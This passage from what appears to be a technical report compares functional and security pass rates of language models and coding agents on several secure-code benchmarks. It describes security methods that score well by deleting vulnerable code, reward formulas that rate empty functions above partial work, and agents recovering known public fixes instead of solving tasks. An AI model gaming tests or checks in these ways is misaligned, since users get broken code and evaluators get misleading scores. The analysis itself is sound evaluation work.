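F stays between 81% and 84% across the rows, while J ranges from 25% to 60%. Similar functional scores can therefore occur with very different levels of security, even for one model on one kind of task. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do much better.

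### DualGauge, where almost nothing passes

DualGauge has 287 tasks in Python, JavaScript and C/C++, with an average of 6.5 functional and 6.6 security tests per task. Pathak (2025), in *DualGuage* (the title misspells the benchmark's name), used it to test 21 models in 25 configurations, with one solution per task. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort did best. It passed all functional tests on 45.42% of tasks, but only 5.99% of its solutions also passed all the security tests. Pathak published detailed figures for ten models:

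| DualGauge | F | Passes all security tests | J | J/F | Individual security tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 45.42% | 15.85% | 5.99% | 13.2% | 48.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.15% | 8.19% | 2.85% | 7.3% | 30.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.97% | 10.21% | 3.17% | 8.6% | 35.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.40% | 9.22% | 2.48% | 7.2% | 35.31% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 34.15% | 8.10% | 3.87% | 11.3% | 30.06% |
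| Grok 4 Fast | 29.93% | 7.75% | 3.17% | 10.6% | 26.86% |
| GPT-4 | 27.21% | 4.59% | 1.41% | 5.2% | 20.03% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.32% | 4.91% | 1.05% | 4.0% | 20.02% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.17% | 9.09% | 3.85% | 15.3% | 29.88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.22% | 2.93% | 0.37% | 2.1% | 16.81% |

Ranked by J, the models are GPT-5, DeepSeek Chat, Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok (tied), Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4, Qwen and Llama. The rank correlation is 0.53 between F and J and 0.37 between F and J/F, and neither is statistically significant. Much of the disagreement between F and J comes from Haiku, which is ninth on F and third on J. Without Haiku, their correlation would be 0.76.

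The ranking on J depends on only a few tasks. The percentages are consistent with 17 working and secure solutions for GPT-5, 11 each for DeepSeek and Haiku, 8 for Sonnet and one for Llama. One more success would have moved Sonnet from sixth place to fourth.

The last column uses far more of the data because it counts every security test separately. Its rank correlation with F is 0.88. F doesn't cap this measure as it caps J, although a program that crashes immediately will probably fail both kinds of test. So DualGauge offers some support for the pattern in the other two benchmarks, despite its weak correlation on J.

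In the same results, a developer who kept only the programs that passed the functional tests would not have consistently gained security. Among GPT-5's programs, 13% of those that worked passed all the security tests, compared with 18% of those that didn't work. Failing programs also did better on security for five of the other nine models and worse for four. Failing programs may sometimes do better because a program that does less gives an attacker less to exploit.

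DualGauge's reliance on language models is a reason for caution. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 drafted the security tests, which two experts then edited. Haiku runs each program, and several language models judge whether it behaved securely. Haiku and DeepSeek, two of the models with unexpectedly good results on J, come from companies whose models helped in this process. That may be a coincidence, but Pathak doesn't test for bias. Von Arx and colleagues did test for it in their own benchmark and found no sign that models did better on scenarios they had helped create.

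### Security gained by breaking the code

Researchers have developed several methods for making models write safer code. They usually evaluated these methods by scanning code from one set of tasks for vulnerabilities and running functional tests on code from another. A model can do well on both by writing good code for ordinary problems and useless code whenever a task looks dangerous.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) retested four such methods by measuring function and security on the same code. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model on secure and insecure examples. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of words as it generates code, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on a scanner's findings. The study used more than 2,300 Python tasks from two collections, BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT+. It counted a program as secure only if none of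 three scanners flagged it, so its J still depends on what scanners can detect.

In one case, a model had to write code that creates a set of files, each containing a random number. Its first attempt worked but had a vulnerability. With CodeGuard+, only the imports and the opening line of the function remained, so no scanner could find anything wrong with the code.

Dai and colleagues examined 183 DeepSeek-Coder programs that security methods had changed from working but insecure to apparently secure but broken. In 143 of them (78%), the method had removed the vulnerable code. A few others contained junk, such as the word "task" repeated many times. The methods also damaged code that needed no fixing. On BigCodeBench, PromSec broke 70% of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had been both working and secure.

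PromSec's effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo shows how the choice of measure can hide the damage:

| GPT-3.5 Turbo on BigCodeBench | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the scanner Bandit finds secure | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| F | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| J | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| J/F | 63% | 77% |

The scanner's score and J/F both improve, but the user gets fewer programs that both work and are secure. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern with SafeCoder. It cut a CodeLlama model's F on CWEval from 30.8% to 15.4% and its J from 13.8% to 7.4%, while J/F rose slightly, from 45% to 48%. Anyone who reports J/F should therefore also report J.

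On BigCodeBench, CodeGuard+ did raise J for CodeLlama and Mistral, but Dai and colleagues had given it a list of weaknesses to avoid, drawn from the scanners' findings in the original model's code. All the models in their study are small or old, so the results are better evidence about how to test a security method than about what current models can do.

### Whether one failed test should count as insecure

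If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of seven DualGauge security tests for a task, and the tests were independent, it would pass all seven on only about half of such tasks. Requiring a program to pass every test also treats a program with one minor weakness like one with five serious ones, and it makes models look worse as testers add tests.

The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one way in. The redirect function passed half of its security tests, but its users are still exposed because an attacker will choose an address that works. Functional benchmarks are just as strict about partial passes.

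This reply is convincing when the question is whether to deploy a program, provided that each test represents an attack that matters. It is weaker for comparing models. If nearly every program fails, as on DualGauge, J discards most of the information, and the share of individual tests passed distinguishes the models better.

Requiring a program to pass every test also compounds grading errors. When Pathak checked 150 cases by hand, DualGauge's language-model judges had a recall of 78%, meaning that they recognised 78% of the cases they should have. Pathak doesn't say whether these cases were passes or failures. If they were passes, and the errors were independent, a perfectly secure program would be marked as passing an average set of security tests only about 19% of the time. Judging errors could then account for much of the drop from 45.42% to 5.99%.

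Dai and colleagues propose relaxing the functional side instead. They argue that a secure program which passes most of its functional tests may need only a few more lines, so it deserves some credit. Their measure, SAFE, gives an insecure program 0 and a secure one

(e^p − 1) / (e − 1)

where p is the share of functional tests it passes and e is about 2.718. A secure program that passes every test scores 1, one that passes three-quarters scores 0.65, and one that passes half scores 0.38. The curve rewards the last few tests more than the first few.

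Even on SAFE, the softer measure, PromSec lowers GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on BigCodeBench from 0.44 to 0.38. For GPT-4o on SecCodePLT+, PromSec lowers J from 4.0% to 3.5% but raises SAFE from 0.107 to 0.123. In that case it helps a developer who is willing to finish the code by hand but hurts one who wants to use it as it is.

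## Coding agents tested on real repositories

CWEval, BaxBench and DualGauge have a model write a new program from a prompt. Professional developers more often change a large existing project, and many now give that work to a coding agent. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that tests how agents implement features in real projects. "Vibe coding" means letting an agent write the code with little supervision. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has since extended the tests to commercial agents.

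In April 2026, the agents with higher functional pass rates tended to have a smaller share of working solutions that were secure. This pattern had mostly disappeared by June. In September the best agents scored well on both measures, but more than half of their working solutions still had the vulnerability that the task tests for.

### How SusVibes builds a task

Each task starts from a vulnerability that a project's developers have already fixed. Zhao and colleagues collected more than 20,000 such fixes, about 3,000 of them in Python, and kept only those where the developers had also changed the project's tests. One fix concerns `verify_password`, the function that checks a password when someone logs in to a website built with Django.

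Zhao and colleagues then take the version of the project from just before the fix. One AI agent deletes the whole feature, and another writes a request for it in the style of a GitHub issue. Both work from this vulnerable version so nothing about the fix can leak into the request. A third agent checks the developers' fixed code line by line against the request. If a line does something the request doesn't call for, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

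Finally, Zhao and colleagues run the tests on three versions of the project, and keep the task only if the results are as follows:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Original feature, before the fix | pass | fail |
| Original feature, after the fix | pass | pass |

The security tests are the ones the developers added with the fix, and the agent never sees them. It receives the request and the project with the feature missing, and it can run and revise its own code. The prompt ends with a general reminder to pay attention to security, which CWEval's prompts don't include.

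Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version of `verify_password` that passed the functional tests but immediately rejected any account without a usable password. Django takes longer to reject a user name that doesn't exist, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which user names are real.

SusVibes has 200 such tasks from 108 projects, covering 77 types of weakness in the CWE catalogue. The projects average 162,000 lines of code, and the developers' own solutions average 172 lines. A typical task has about 69 functional tests and four security tests. SecureAgentBench, from another research group, also builds its tasks from vulnerability fixes in real repositories, but it has only 105 tasks and covers 11 types of weakness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later presented a revised SusVibes, again under the title *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, with 186 tasks and 79 types of weakness.

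Tests on real projects can check for weaknesses that depend on the rest of the code, which Veracode had to leave out. In one task, the agent has to let users read the error log of Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. The original code served the log as an ordinary file, which Home Assistant does without checking for a login, so anyone on the network could read the log. An agent can avoid this mistake only if it finds out how the project handles logins.

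### What the scores can't show

Zhao and colleagues include a task in SusVibes only if the original code worked and was vulnerable, so the developers who wrote it would score 100% for function and 0% for security. SusVibes therefore can't show that agents are less careful than human developers.

For the same reason, the results don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), the post that launched Endor Labs' leaderboard, states that about 83% of the code from the best agents contains vulnerabilities. The figure seems to be 100% minus the best score at the time, 17.3%. If so, it also counts every non-working solution as vulnerable. Of the top-scoring agent's working solutions, 72% were insecure, and all of its working solutions were for features that people had previously implemented insecurely.

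The security tests check only for the vulnerability that the developers fixed, so a solution that passes may have others. Some tests are too strict because they require details that an agent could hardly guess. Endor Labs leaves the tasks with these tests out of its scores. Its published percentages fit a total of 179 tasks, so it leaves out 21 of the 200.

### The first results

Zhao and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit a project. SWE-agent and OpenHands are open-source harnesses, and Claude Code is Anthropic's. As before, F is the functional pass rate, J the secure-and-working rate and J/F the secure share of working code. (SusVibes calls the first two FuncPass and SecPass.)

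| Model | Harness | F | J | J/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent | 61.0% | 10.5% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 49.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 44.0% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | Claude Code | 43.5% | 8.0% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 | OpenHands | 37.0% | 9.0% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | SWE-agent | 22.5% | 6.0% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands | 21.5% | 8.5% | 40% |
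| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-agent | 19.5% | 7.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Code | 15.0% | 4.5% | 30% |

In the revised benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent scored 57% and 11.8%, much the same as in the first row.

Across the nine rows, F correlates with J at +0.69 and with J/F at −0.77. (All the correlations in this section were calculated for this report from the published scores.) Agents that solved more tasks tended to produce a somewhat larger number of secure solutions, but a smaller share of their solutions was secure. On CWEval and BaxBench, that share rose with F.

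The tasks that only the stronger agents solved may also have been harder to secure, so Zhao and colleagues compared the three models on the 29 tasks that all of them had solved in OpenHands. Gemini still did best, with eight secure solutions (27.6%), compared with six for Kimi (20.7%) and five for Claude (17.2%). But a difference of three tasks is too small to show that Gemini generally writes more secure code.

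Zhao and colleagues found clearer evidence when they also tested Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In OpenHands, F rose from 21.5% to 53.5%, while J rose only from 8.5% to 9.0%. In Claude Code, F more than doubled, but J stayed at 4.5%. J rose more in SWE-agent, from 7.0% to 11.0%. Someone who upgraded because of the functional score would have received many more working features but, in two of the three harnesses, almost no more secure ones.

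### Thirteen agents in April 2026

Endor Labs sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Before it tested new agents, it repeated four of the original experiments. Most of its results were close to those of Zhao and colleagues, but Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent scored 55.0% instead of 61.0% for function and 7.5% instead of 10.5% for security. A difference of a few points between two agents may therefore not show that one is better.

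The first leaderboard had 13 entries, each a harness combined with a model:

| Harness and model | F | J | J/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 13.4% | 18% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% | 10.1% | 14% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 7.8% | 13% |
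| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.3 | 48.0% | 12.8% | 27% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | 41.9% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3 Pro | 31.8% | 7.3% | 23% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.7% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 5.0% | 26% |

The functional score (F) correlates at about +0.48 with the share of tasks solved securely (J) and at about −0.63 with the secure share of solved tasks (J/F). Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor had the highest functional score and the lowest secure share. It solved more than four times as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro in Claude Code, but fewer than twice as many securely.

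The 13 entries aren't independent, because they cover only nine models, four of which appear twice. If they were independent, a correlation beyond ±0.55 would be statistically significant, so only the −0.63 correlation would qualify. Averaging the two entries for each repeated model changes the correlations from +0.48 to +0.44 and from −0.63 to −0.54, and neither is significant with nine models.

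Compagna concluded from this leaderboard that agents were getting much better at writing working code but "not getting better at writing safe code". That was a reasonable reading of the table, but it was out of date two days later, when *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported the first J above 20%.

### New rules and the June table

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) explains how Endor Labs revised its scoring in June. The old method counted failed tests and compared the total with an allowance for expected failures. One task, from the image library Pillow, had an allowance of three, so a solution that failed two tests counted as secure even though one of them was the task's only security test. The new method checks whether the relevant security tests passed. Endor Labs also became stricter about solutions that agents had not worked out for themselves.

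The June table is the newest full one that can be compared with April's. It has 21 entries. Nine are April entries with new scores, four are old entries that Endor Labs did not re-score, and eight are new:

| New entries in June | F | J | J/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 18.4% | 23% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.3% | 17.9% | 23% |
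| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 75.4% | 14.0% | 19% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |

The correlations changed considerably:

| Entries | F and J | F and J/F |
|---|---|---|
| April's 13, with April scores | +0.48 | −0.63 |
| The same 13, with June scores where available | +0.59 | −0.36 |
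| All 21 in June | +0.68 | −0.09 |
| The 17 scored under the June rules | +0.46 | −0.20 |

The second row shows that new models account for only half of the change in the last column. The other half appeared when Endor Labs re-scored agents it had already tested, so April's negative correlation was partly due to the scoring.

The last row gives the fairest comparison because every entry in it follows the same rules. In that row, the secure share of working code is almost unrelated to the functional score. J seems to rise with F, but the correlation (0.48 across 17 entries) falls just short of significance and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro in Cursor, which is last on both measures. Without that entry, the correlation drops to 0.22. A buyer could therefore use the functional score to avoid a very weak agent, but not to identify the most secure of the strong ones.

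Two of the entries show how little a functional score could help predict security. In Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both scored 84.9% for function, but 43 of GPT-5.5's working solutions were secure, compared with 20 of Opus 4.6's.

A study from outside Endor Labs found a similar gap between the two scores. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Ilya Kabanov gave 200 tasks from two established benchmarks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. So the secure share of each model's working code was somewhere between 25% and 43%. The same four models range from 20% to 36% in Endor Labs' June table. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, paid for Kabanov's study but said it did not design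 the tests.

### Higher scores on both measures

Security scores rose quickly over the summer, but not always together with functional scores. In June, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported a record security score of 29% for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor, with a functional score of 72.6%. The same model had scored 19.0% on security and 59.8% on function in Claude Code (Compagna, 2026). In July, *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* (Compagna, 2026) reported that Sonnet 5 solved 83.2% of the tasks but only 19.6% securely.

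Then came two models that did well on both. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 the highest scores so far for both function and security. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, put OpenAI's new model a few points behind. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, compared them with three earlier models:

| Harness and model | F | J | J/F | Working but insecure solutions |
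|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% | 89 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% | 86 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% | 74 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% | 85 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% | 73 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, with 179 tasks.

Over 40% of the working solutions from Fable 5.1 and Astra were secure, compared with 9% for Opus 4.6 in Cursor, which had the highest functional score in April. That comparison slightly exaggerates the progress, because the June rules had already raised the older figure to 13%. The September scores also may not follow the June rules exactly. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported a functional score of 70.9% and a security score of 23.5% for Sol in July, six more solutions on each measure than in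 September. Fable 5.1's security score is 37.4% in two of the September posts and 36.9% in the third, a difference of one task. These differences are too small to explain a rise of about 30 percentage points in the share of working solutions that are secure.

The two upgrades in the table are more reliable evidence, because the scores come from the same month and the harness stayed the same. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, working solutions rose from 121 to 147 and secure ones from 36 to 61, so the number of working but insecure solutions rose by only one. From Fable 5.0 to 5.1, working solutions rose from 108 to 156 and secure ones from 35 to 67. The secure share improved here too, but the number of working but insecure solutions rose by 16. A team that merged everything that passed the tests would have had more vulnerabilities after this upgrade, along with many more finished features. Some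 of Fable 5.1's gain came from finishing every task, whereas timeouts had lowered Fable 5.0's scores.

Across the five entries, F correlates with J at +0.94 and with J/F at +0.78. Only the first exceeds the significance threshold of 0.88 for five entries, and the entries are not a random sample. Haynes compared two new models with a few of their predecessors and rivals, so the correlations mainly reflect that newer models were better at both. The order of the top three is also uncertain, because each agent attempted each task once, which gives a security score near 35% a margin of error of about seven points.

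The results show that passing the functional tests is far from enough to establish that code is secure, but they can't support Haynes's stronger claim that passing "tells you nothing about security". To test that claim, Endor Labs would have to compare the security of solutions that work with that of solutions that fail, and SusVibes gives a security score only to those that work.

### Known fixes and the adjusted scores

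Because the tasks come from public projects, the correct fixes are public too. Some agents recovered a known fix instead of solving the task, and Endor Labs adjusts its scores by counting such solutions as failures. The adjustment is large for some models:

| Claude Code with | F before | F after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
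| Claude Fable 5.0 | 77.1% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% |

Known fixes raise the security score proportionally more than the functional score, because they contain the lines that the security tests check. For Opus 5, the percentages imply that Endor Labs removed 33 working solutions, of which 25 (76%) were secure. Only 44% of the remaining 132 were secure. A security benchmark built from public fixes can therefore make a model seem much better at writing secure code than it is.

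Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 on security by five points before the adjustment but trails by five points after it. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the unadjusted score gives credit for known answers, while the adjusted score counts every affected task as a failure, even though the agent might have solved some of them on its own. Without those tasks, Opus 5 has 58 secure solutions out of 146 tasks (39.7%) and Fable 5.1 has 67 out of 167 (40.1%), which is practically a tie.

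Deciding which solutions to remove takes judgement, and Endor Labs leaves the final decision on each suspicious case to a language model. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's solution matched the real fix character for character. Endor Labs accepted it because the fix had only two lines and the surrounding code left hardly any other way to write them. Endor Labs confirmed no cases for GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's scores are the same before and after the removals.

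The adjustment also affects the correlations, because it can lower a model's functional score without any change in how well the model codes. The clearest example is from November, when Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported that Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model, matched Fable 5.1 on security but scored 22 points lower on function. Endor Labs had removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions. Its 64.8% score represents 116 working solutions out of 179 tasks, so if all 63 removed solutions had worked and belonged to the scored tasks, its unadjusted functional score would have been 100%.

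Adding Fable 5.2 to the five September entries lowers the correlation between F and J from +0.94 to about +0.64, and the correlation between F and J/F from +0.78 to about +0.14. A buyer who saw only the adjusted functional scores would conclude that Fable 5.2 was much worse at coding than its predecessor, but it may have passed the functional tests on more tasks.

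## Why working code can be insecure, and what narrows the gap

Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the best agents on SusVibes in September 2026, yet more than half of its working solutions had the vulnerability that each task tests for. Researchers have blamed what the tests check, what training rewards, the public code that models learn from, the difficulty of following data through a program, and the length of the code. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and none explains the results alone. Experiments that change the prompt or the procedure are more informative. In these experiments, models often left out defences they could name, and planning for attacks before coding helped much more than reminding them to be careful.

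### Tests cover only what someone asked for

A functional test checks that a program does what the request describes, but an attacker can send input that the request never mentions, such as a quotation mark in a user name or a line break in a log entry. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested four open-weight models on CWEval with an ordinary prompt. Of the samples that worked, 29.2% failed the security tests. In one example, the generated code stored a value without checking it for line breaks.

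This explains why tests miss a flaw, but not why the model writes it. The secure version of `find_user` is no longer than the insecure one and passes the same tests. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that developers usually don't state security requirements, and that generated code then defaults to the insecure option.

Prompts that don't mention security are only part of the reason working code can be insecure. Zhao and colleagues named the relevant type of weakness in each SusVibes prompt they gave Claude Sonnet 4. The published percentages imply that 75 of its 103 working solutions were still insecure.

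### Training rewards code that passes

Developers often improve a model's coding with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If an attempt scores 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, both versions of `find_user` score 1, so training does little to change which version the model tends to write.

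*Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly argues that benchmarks measuring only function may encourage developers to give security a lower priority during training. It also finds that too little is known about models' training data to study such questions properly.

An obvious remedy is to add security to the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses

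R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec

where R_func reflects the functional tests, and R_sec starts at 1 and falls when the scanner Bandit finds insecure patterns. Suppose the scanner's findings lower R_sec to 0.5 for the insecure `find_user`. It then earns 0.8 and the secure version earns 1, so training favours the secure one.

The formula can score an empty function above a partly working program. If R_func is the share of tests passed, an empty function earns 0.4, because it fails every test but contains nothing for the scanner to flag. A program that passes half its tests and has an R_sec of 0 earns only 0.3, even though it may be closer to what the user wanted. The pilot experiment couldn't show whether the security term helps, because Bandit found no problems in any model's code, so every program received the same 0.4 for security.

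*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes SecCoderX, a training method meant to keep a model from earning rewards with empty code. A second model judges whether the code is vulnerable, and the new code is also compared with what the model wrote before this training. Large changes in length lower the reward, and secure code earns a high reward only if it keeps the earlier structure. This takes less work than writing tests for every task, but code can keep its length and structure and still stop working.

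Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how security training changed the functional pass rate (F) and the secure-and-working rate (J). They compared Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, with two versions of it that had received extra training. One was trained with the SafeCoder method and the other, PurpCodeRL, with reinforcement learning on safety rules.

| | CWEval, F | CWEval, J | BaxBench, F | BaxBench, J |
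|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| PurpCodeRL | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |

SafeCoder improved both scores on BaxBench but neither on CWEval. PurpCodeRL lowered J by 11 points on CWEval. Patir and colleagues write that PurpCodeRL also did worse than the original model on BaxBench, but in their table its J is higher by about three of the 392 tasks.

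So security training can raise or lower both scores. Patir and colleagues point out that this kind of training can conflate refusing dangerous requests with writing secure code, so PurpCodeRL's results don't isolate the effect of the reward. Testing whether functional rewards cause insecure code would require training the same model twice on the same tasks, once with a security term in the reward and once without.

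### Habits learned from public code

Models learn to program largely from public code, and some of it is insecure. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models appeared to base suggestions on insecure code in their training data. Results in Java offer some support for this explanation. Veracode noted that many models do much worse in Java even on SQL injection, which they usually avoid in other languages. The defence is the same in Java as in Python, so difficulty is probably not the reason. Veracode's explanation, that the training data includes old Java code, is more plausible.

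But public code also contains the corrections. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* describes a path traversal flaw in Starlette, a Python web framework. The developers fixed the flaw in 2023, and it is recorded in the CVE list, a public register of vulnerabilities in particular products. In 2026 a coding agent rebuilt the feature with the same flaw, although its training data very probably included the fix. Perhaps a fix appears in a few places while the insecure pattern appears in thousands.

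Public code alone doesn't seem to determine these habits. Models from different companies presumably learn from much of the same code, yet in Veracode's October 2025 tests, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored at least 11 points higher than the latest models from Anthropic and Google. Either the companies select their data very differently, or later training can override what a model learned from public code.

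### Local patterns and data from elsewhere

In its July 2026 report, Veracode attributes its very uneven pass rates to how much of the program a model has to understand. Sending a value separately from an SQL command is safe wherever the value came from, so a model can learn this as a fixed pattern. Veracode argues that to prevent cross-site scripting or log injection, a model has to know whether text came from a user, which means following it through the program. Veracode concludes that more training data won't solve this problem, which it calls "an architectural limitation".

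Veracode's test can't support that conclusion, because it shows the model only one function, and a human expert couldn't trace the data from that either. The function can also be safe by default without any tracing, if it neutralises all text before putting it into a web page and removes line breaks from anything it writes to a log. Text that the program neutralises twice can come out garbled, with O'Brien appearing as `O&#39;Brien`, but a model could still learn this approach.

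Vonk argues that the fix for cross-site scripting is nearly always the same. For example, assigning text to `textContent` instead of `innerHTML` stops the browser from treating the text as part of the page's code. Vonk sees log injection as different because there is no equivalent safe function to call, but a model can remove line breaks without one.

The newest models seem to avoid cross-site scripting in about 42% of Veracode's tasks, compared with about 15% for older models, judging by the shift in Veracode's pooled averages. According to Vonk, Chris Wysopal of Veracode doesn't think this gain proves that models can identify which inputs come from users and trace where they go. The models may have only learned the safe pattern, but that would still mean training can reduce a flaw that Veracode had described as architectural.

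A fairer test would give a model the same function with and without the rest of the program. SusVibes is closer to that test because its agents can read the entire project. Most of their working solutions are still insecure, so access to the rest of the program isn't enough to make code secure. But the best agents' scores rose sharply during 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

### More code, more places for a mistake

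Suppose a program has n places where a vulnerability could occur, and each has an independent chance p of containing one. The chance of at least one vulnerability is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of introducing a vulnerability at each place where one could occur, a program with two such places has about a 10% chance of being vulnerable, and a program with ten has about a 40% chance. A stronger model could therefore make fewer mistakes per line and still produce vulnerable programs more often, if it writes enough extra code. Sonar's first five models are consistent with this, since the ones that passed more tests wrote more code and had more findings in total.

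GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern, since it wrote more Java than any of those five models but had the fewest vulnerabilities. Code length also can't be the main reason for failures on CWEval and SusVibes, where the security tests check for a particular flaw in the requested feature and don't cover mistakes elsewhere.

Kaspersky's *The hidden dangers of AI coding* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised existing code. After five rounds, the code had 37% more critical vulnerabilities than the first version. The experiment shows that unchecked revision can add vulnerabilities, but not whether length is the cause, because revisions change code as well as lengthen it. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to compare long and short solutions to the same task from the same model.

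### Knowing a defence without using it

Gaps in security knowledge might also lead a model to write insecure code. Patir and colleagues tested models' knowledge with 6,382 questions about 456 secure-coding rules from OWASP and CERT, two organisations that publish security guidance for programmers. The questions covered what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. Qwen2.5-14B, its two security-trained versions and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini averaged between 86% and 97%, depending on the set of rules. They were weakest at explaining why breaking a rule in C or C++ causes a vulnerability.

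Patir and colleagues then subtracted J from each model's knowledge score. The average difference was 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. These numbers exaggerate how often models fail to apply what they know about security, because programs that don't work also lower J. Qwen2.5-14B built a working backend for only 12.8% of the BaxBench tasks, so the difference would have been large even if all of those backends had been secure.

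In one task, SafeCoder had to write code that places a user's value in an HTTP header, one of the lines of information a server sends before a web page. An attacker who can insert a line break there can add their own headers. The code checked only that the value could be encoded as UTF-8, the usual text format. UTF-8 can encode line breaks, so the attack worked. In another task, SafeCoder's code put a user's text into a web page with no protection, although SafeCoder could explain the defence when asked.

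*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could find security flaws in their own code. The researchers used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to prove that 89 pieces of generated code were vulnerable, then asked each model to review the code it had written. The models correctly identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Because the test included no safe code, a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, and the result doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

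Knowledge may still matter. Across ten models, Patir and colleagues found a rank correlation between knowledge and J of 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench. The BaxBench correlation just misses statistical significance. A more capable model would probably do better at both the questions and the coding, so the correlation doesn't show that teaching a model more rules would make its code safer.

### Kabanov's experiment with coding agents

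Ilya Kabanov's July 2026 study tested whether agents would use their knowledge if someone made them think about security first. IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps* describes him as an MIT research affiliate and former Google manager who founded a small laboratory, The Weather Report. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, the company initiated and paid for the study, while the laboratory controlled the choice of models and benchmarks, the design and the conclusions.

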